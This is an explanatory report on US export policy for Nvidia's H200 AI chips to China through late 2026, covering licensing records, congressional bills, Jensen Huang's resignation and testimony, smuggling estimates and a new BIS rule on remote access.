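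One objection was that Washington could cut off the H200 as it had the H20, whose sale it stopped in April 2025 after companies had built their systems around it. *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged. Commentators also worried that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies needed sales and experience, and that Nvidia's chips might contain backdoors.

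Their last objection was to CUDA. Supporters of the sales hoped that buyers would come to depend on American software, and these commentators saw that dependence as a reason not to buy.

This is a serious problem for the administration's strategy, because China will become dependent on American chips only if Beijing lets companies adopt them on a large scale. Tang and Tran expected China to use the H200 as a stopgap while its own industry grew. Bresnick adds that Beijing would keep subsidising Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington did, because it knows American policy could change at any time. On that view, whether the US sells the H200 would have little effect on how fast Huawei advances.

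### Licences and deliveries

The United States licensed H200 sales well before China permitted them. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun, but that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, quotes him as saying, "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial". The Commerce Department kept granting licences, including one for a unit of ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker.

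On 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS's licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls them the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control law. Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

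| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Others | about 608,000 |
| Total | 879,868 |

All four named companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes. Being listed does not by itself mean that BIS broke its rule, because the rule uses the bureau's separate definition of a military user. The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

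The total is between IFP's central estimate of the cap, 817,000, and its upper limit of one million. If that estimate is right, within four months of issuing the rule BIS had approved about as many chips as the rule allowed. The total is well above the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock before it restarted production. Unless AMD's share was far larger than the 29,600 chips IFP thought it could export, some of the licences must have covered newly made H200s, for which IFP found strong evidence of diversion.

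EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the entries in the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so approval did not mean delivery. At $27,000 each, the approved chips would have been worth almost $24 billion, yet in August Nvidia forecast $108 billion in revenue for its next quarter without counting on any from data-centre computing chips in China. Its November forecast also excluded China, according to Wraight's *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (2026).

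By then Nvidia had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China, at least for the time being. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Huang's resignation, told investors this on 17 November. Three days later Nvidia said its "limited shipments" had been legal and authorised, and that it had stopped them despite having further approvals.

Neither Kessler nor Nvidia gave a number, so the total remains uncertain. The evidence suggests that only a small fraction of the 879,868 approved chips were shipped, and a few tens of thousands of H200s would barely change the ratios in IFP's model. The policy may still have delayed chips for American customers. If the 250,000 H200s made early in 2026 used memory that would otherwise have gone into B200s, they displaced up to 187,500 B200s, whether or not the H200s reached China.

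### Pressure on BIS staff

In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals. According to Stanciuc's account of the story, two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over the objections of other government departments. If so, this would seem to conflict with the rule, under which BIS and the other reviewing agencies decide on applications together.

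The allegation rests on anonymous sources but has some support. Wang and Delach report that the State Department was already holding up H200 exports in February and pushing for tighter conditions, so the departments did disagree. The licensing records are harder to interpret. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies requested, which might reflect careful selection or just the cap, which would have prevented it from approving much more.

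On 20 November, a BIS spokesperson said that the bureau had a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about H200 licences, including rejections, and that the January rule had added significant security requirements. In the remarks that Broadband Breakfast quotes, the spokesperson did not address the alleged pressure. Nvidia's account conflicts with the suggestion that the approvals were rushed. The company said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

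The House Foreign Affairs Committee separately alleged that Nvidia had asked in the applications to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales to Chinese companies. In its announcement, the committee did not name the possible fronts or say whether BIS approved the requests.

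## Supporters and opponents in Congress, to December 2026

Members of both parties opposed the H200 sales. The most active Republicans were House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast, House China committee chair John Moolenaar, and Senators Jim Banks, Pete Ricketts and Tom Cotton. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons led the Democratic opposition. The Republicans were opposing their own president's policy, and Banks avoided an open break with Trump by presenting his bill as support for him.

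Some of Trump's usual allies outside Congress objected too. On the day Trump announced the sales, Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said they would be "a colossal mistake". In *Don't Feed the Beast*, Smith (2025) quoted the administration's own AI plan, which called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries. He accepted that Washington would have to rethink the controls if China could make competitive chips in comparable numbers.

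The best-documented resistance to new limits came from the White House and the chipmakers. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill. Warren replied that corporate profit could override national security. In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, sided with the companies, arguing in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defence bill should pass without measures that would harm the AI chip industry.

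### The bills

The GAIN AI Act, which Banks and Warren sponsored, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China or other adversaries. The Senate included it in its version of the 2026 defence bill, which passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Nvidia said the act addressed a problem that did not exist, and the White House lobbied against it. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill in early December, just before Trump announced the H200 sales.

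Banks still claimed a partial victory. He said in a July 2026 announcement, reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the January rule had adopted the act's core principles. The rule does require sellers to certify that exports will not delay American orders. But the Senate had voted for this idea two months before IFP published its H200 report, so finding the idea in later policy is not evidence that the report persuaded anyone.

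Ricketts and Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025, with Cotton among the co-sponsors. For 30 months, it would have barred the Commerce Department from licensing the H200 or any other chip better than those China could already buy legally. The bill had not become law a year later, and Reuters did not include it in a November 2026 list of four chip bills that lawmakers were pressing.

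Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House after Trump's announcement. It would treat chip exports somewhat like arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress of a licence, two committees would have 30 days to review it, and Congress could block it by joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress could seldom have stopped a sale that Trump wanted. The notification requirement might have mattered more than the power to block sales, since the public saw detailed H200 licensing records only when Mast released them in November 2026.

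Opponents ran an organised campaign against the bill in January. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a social media post that described the bill as a plot by Trump's opponents and former Obama and Biden staff to weaken the president's authority. Several conservative influencers made similar attacks. Mast's committee nevertheless approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2.

Banks then put an AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill in July, and his version is considerably less strict on the H200. He says it writes the January rule's controls into law. It would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months and let the Commerce Department keep licensing less advanced ones. Before approving a licence, the department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break the rules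 on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. Banks's list of key provisions does not include a power for Congress to block a licence.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Effect on H200 sales | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks, Warren | Allowed after American buyers are served | Passed the Senate in October 2025; left out of the final defence bill |
| SAFE Chips Act | Ricketts, Coons | Banned for 30 months | Not enacted |
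| AI OVERWATCH Act (House) | Mast | Allowed unless Congress blocks a licence | Approved in committee, January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (Senate) | Banks | Allowed if the Commerce Department certifies that conditions are met | Added to the Senate's 2027 defence bill, July 2026 |

The certification could still restrict H200 sales considerably. Under the January rule, the seller certifies the effect on American supply, while Banks's bill would require a government department to certify it to Congress. That might be easy for chips already in stock, but for newly made H200s the department would face the same difficulty that sellers already do.

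Three related bills deal with other ways of getting computing power to China:

- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment for China.

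Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved three export control measures into the defence bill in July, and that Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

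### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to him. US authorities suspect her of spying for the Chinese government, which denies that she is a spy, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Jensen Huang has denied giving her confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026).

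The affair mattered to export policy because Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain chips that it could not legally import. These suspicions do not involve the licensed H200 sales, but they weakened Nvidia's claim to know where its chips were going.

On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for doing so. A Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans were keen to put new restrictions into the defence bill. Lawmakers also turned against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, partly because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. Two people familiar with the matter said senior White House officials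 were discussing whether to force him out.

House Democrats soon asked for strict chip provisions in the defence bill, according to *House Democrats Make Their First Move To Shut Down Trump’s Nvidia Corruption* (Jones and Easley, 2026), an article in an openly partisan newsletter. Scissors and Wong of the American Enterprise Institute accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026).

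Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he left. He later told senators that Trump had called him twice during that time, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials assure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Jones and Easley say that members of both parties criticised Trump's intervention.

The administration was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pressed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that the Commerce Department had obstructed it. But after Mast published the licensing records, Bessent said that Nvidia's exports needed no further restrictions, Broadband Breakfast reported. Officials widely supported closing the routes around the controls, but there was no such wide support for ending the licensed sales.

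### The December testimony

Mast and Moolenaar questioned Huang under oath on 1 December in a closed session that lasted more than 11 hours. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave a closed interview the next day. Huang testified publicly on 3 December before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

Huang's main concession was about smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said in the closed session that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Two days later he told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling.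 He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

The amount of smuggling matters for IFP's estimates, which assumed that 4% of American output was smuggled to China. SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports this with trade records. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, since China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. The records also include ordinary servers, but the average price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000, suggests AI systems.

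At the power draw IFP used for its server comparison, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 800,000 B300s or 1.2 million H200s, before allowing for cooling. The SemiAnalysis figure covers an unstated period and may include many older chips, so it is not directly comparable with IFP's single-year assumption. If the SemiAnalysis figure is even roughly right, though, smuggling has brought China far more computing power than the licensed H200 sales have.

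Huang still supported the sales themselves. He said that selling Blackwells, which are a generation better than the H200, to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also said he was unaware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, and that he would defer to the government on national security.

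According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him proposed security conditions for H200 transfers around early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, and combined the companies' edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he presented it on a call with several US government departments.

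The committee's Republican majority describes this as Chinese military companies helping to write American security conditions. That summary is hostile and does not identify which edits, if any, BIS accepted. Regulators often ask companies whether proposed rules are workable, but these conditions were meant to stop the buyers from misusing the chips. Nvidia, which wanted to make the sale, spoke for those buyers in the government's internal discussions. Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, confirms from the later transcript that Teter discussed Nvidia's efforts to negotiate the conditions.

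Teter also identified Maginfra and New Matrix as the intermediaries that the committee had earlier called possible smuggling fronts. He said Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use the two firms to help with H200 sales. Asked about reports that they might be fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The January rule's ban on military use depends heavily on preventing such diversion, because the civilian buyers and the military are both in China.

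Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said in his own account of the interviews that Teter had considered the government's share of H20 revenue illegal and that Nvidia had used a "workaround" for the H200, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). The workaround was probably the 25% import tariff, which replaced a direct share of revenue. If Meeks reported him correctly, Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, shared the critics' doubts about the August 2025 deal.

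EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that Meeks also said Teter knew of no checks on H200s after they were shipped to China. According to Meeks, the two witnesses disagreed about who was responsible for compliance. Huang said it was Teter, and Teter said it was "a group of people". These are a politician's recollections of a closed session, but they fit Tang and Tran's warning that buyers could redirect chips after import.

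It is unclear how many chips such checks would have to cover. In mid-November EconoTimes reported an estimate that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to be sent on. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of its exports as "limited shipments".

The hearings increased the pressure for legislation. Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members, and the Senate Banking Committee authorised one for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Mast and Moolenaar said Congress must pass export control legislation before the end of the year. Meeks promised to ask more questions in 2027, when Democrats will control the House.

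### The new rule on remote access

While Congress debated, the administration closed one of the main gaps in the controls. BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment, and it came into force on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an Nvidia chip could rent one in a foreign data centre. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

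Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or 220 B300s would reach it, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than developers use to train leading models. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

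BIS made three other changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for many other countries.
- Chip designers without BIS approval have fewer ways to show that the chips they order from factories are not restricted AI chips.
- BIS formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licensing terms for chip exports worldwide and which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

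The Commerce Department seems to have issued the rule reluctantly. BIS normally drafts such rules itself and asks other departments for comments, but BIS (2026) stated that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes McGuire, the CFR analyst, who called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the department had resisted "to the bitter end".

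The rule had quick effects. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They add that a gap remains, because Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

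None of these changes affects the January rule on H200 sales to China. Losing rented capacity could make licensed H200s more attractive to Chinese companies, if Beijing lets them buy the chips.

### The law on 4 December 2026

On 4 December 2026, BIS could still license H200 exports to China and Macau case by case. Nvidia had paused its sales, but no law or regulation required it to.

Congress was close to changing the law, though probably without ending H200 sales. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export control bills, including AI OVERWATCH, to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Leaders expected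 to publish the full text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it and send it to Trump.
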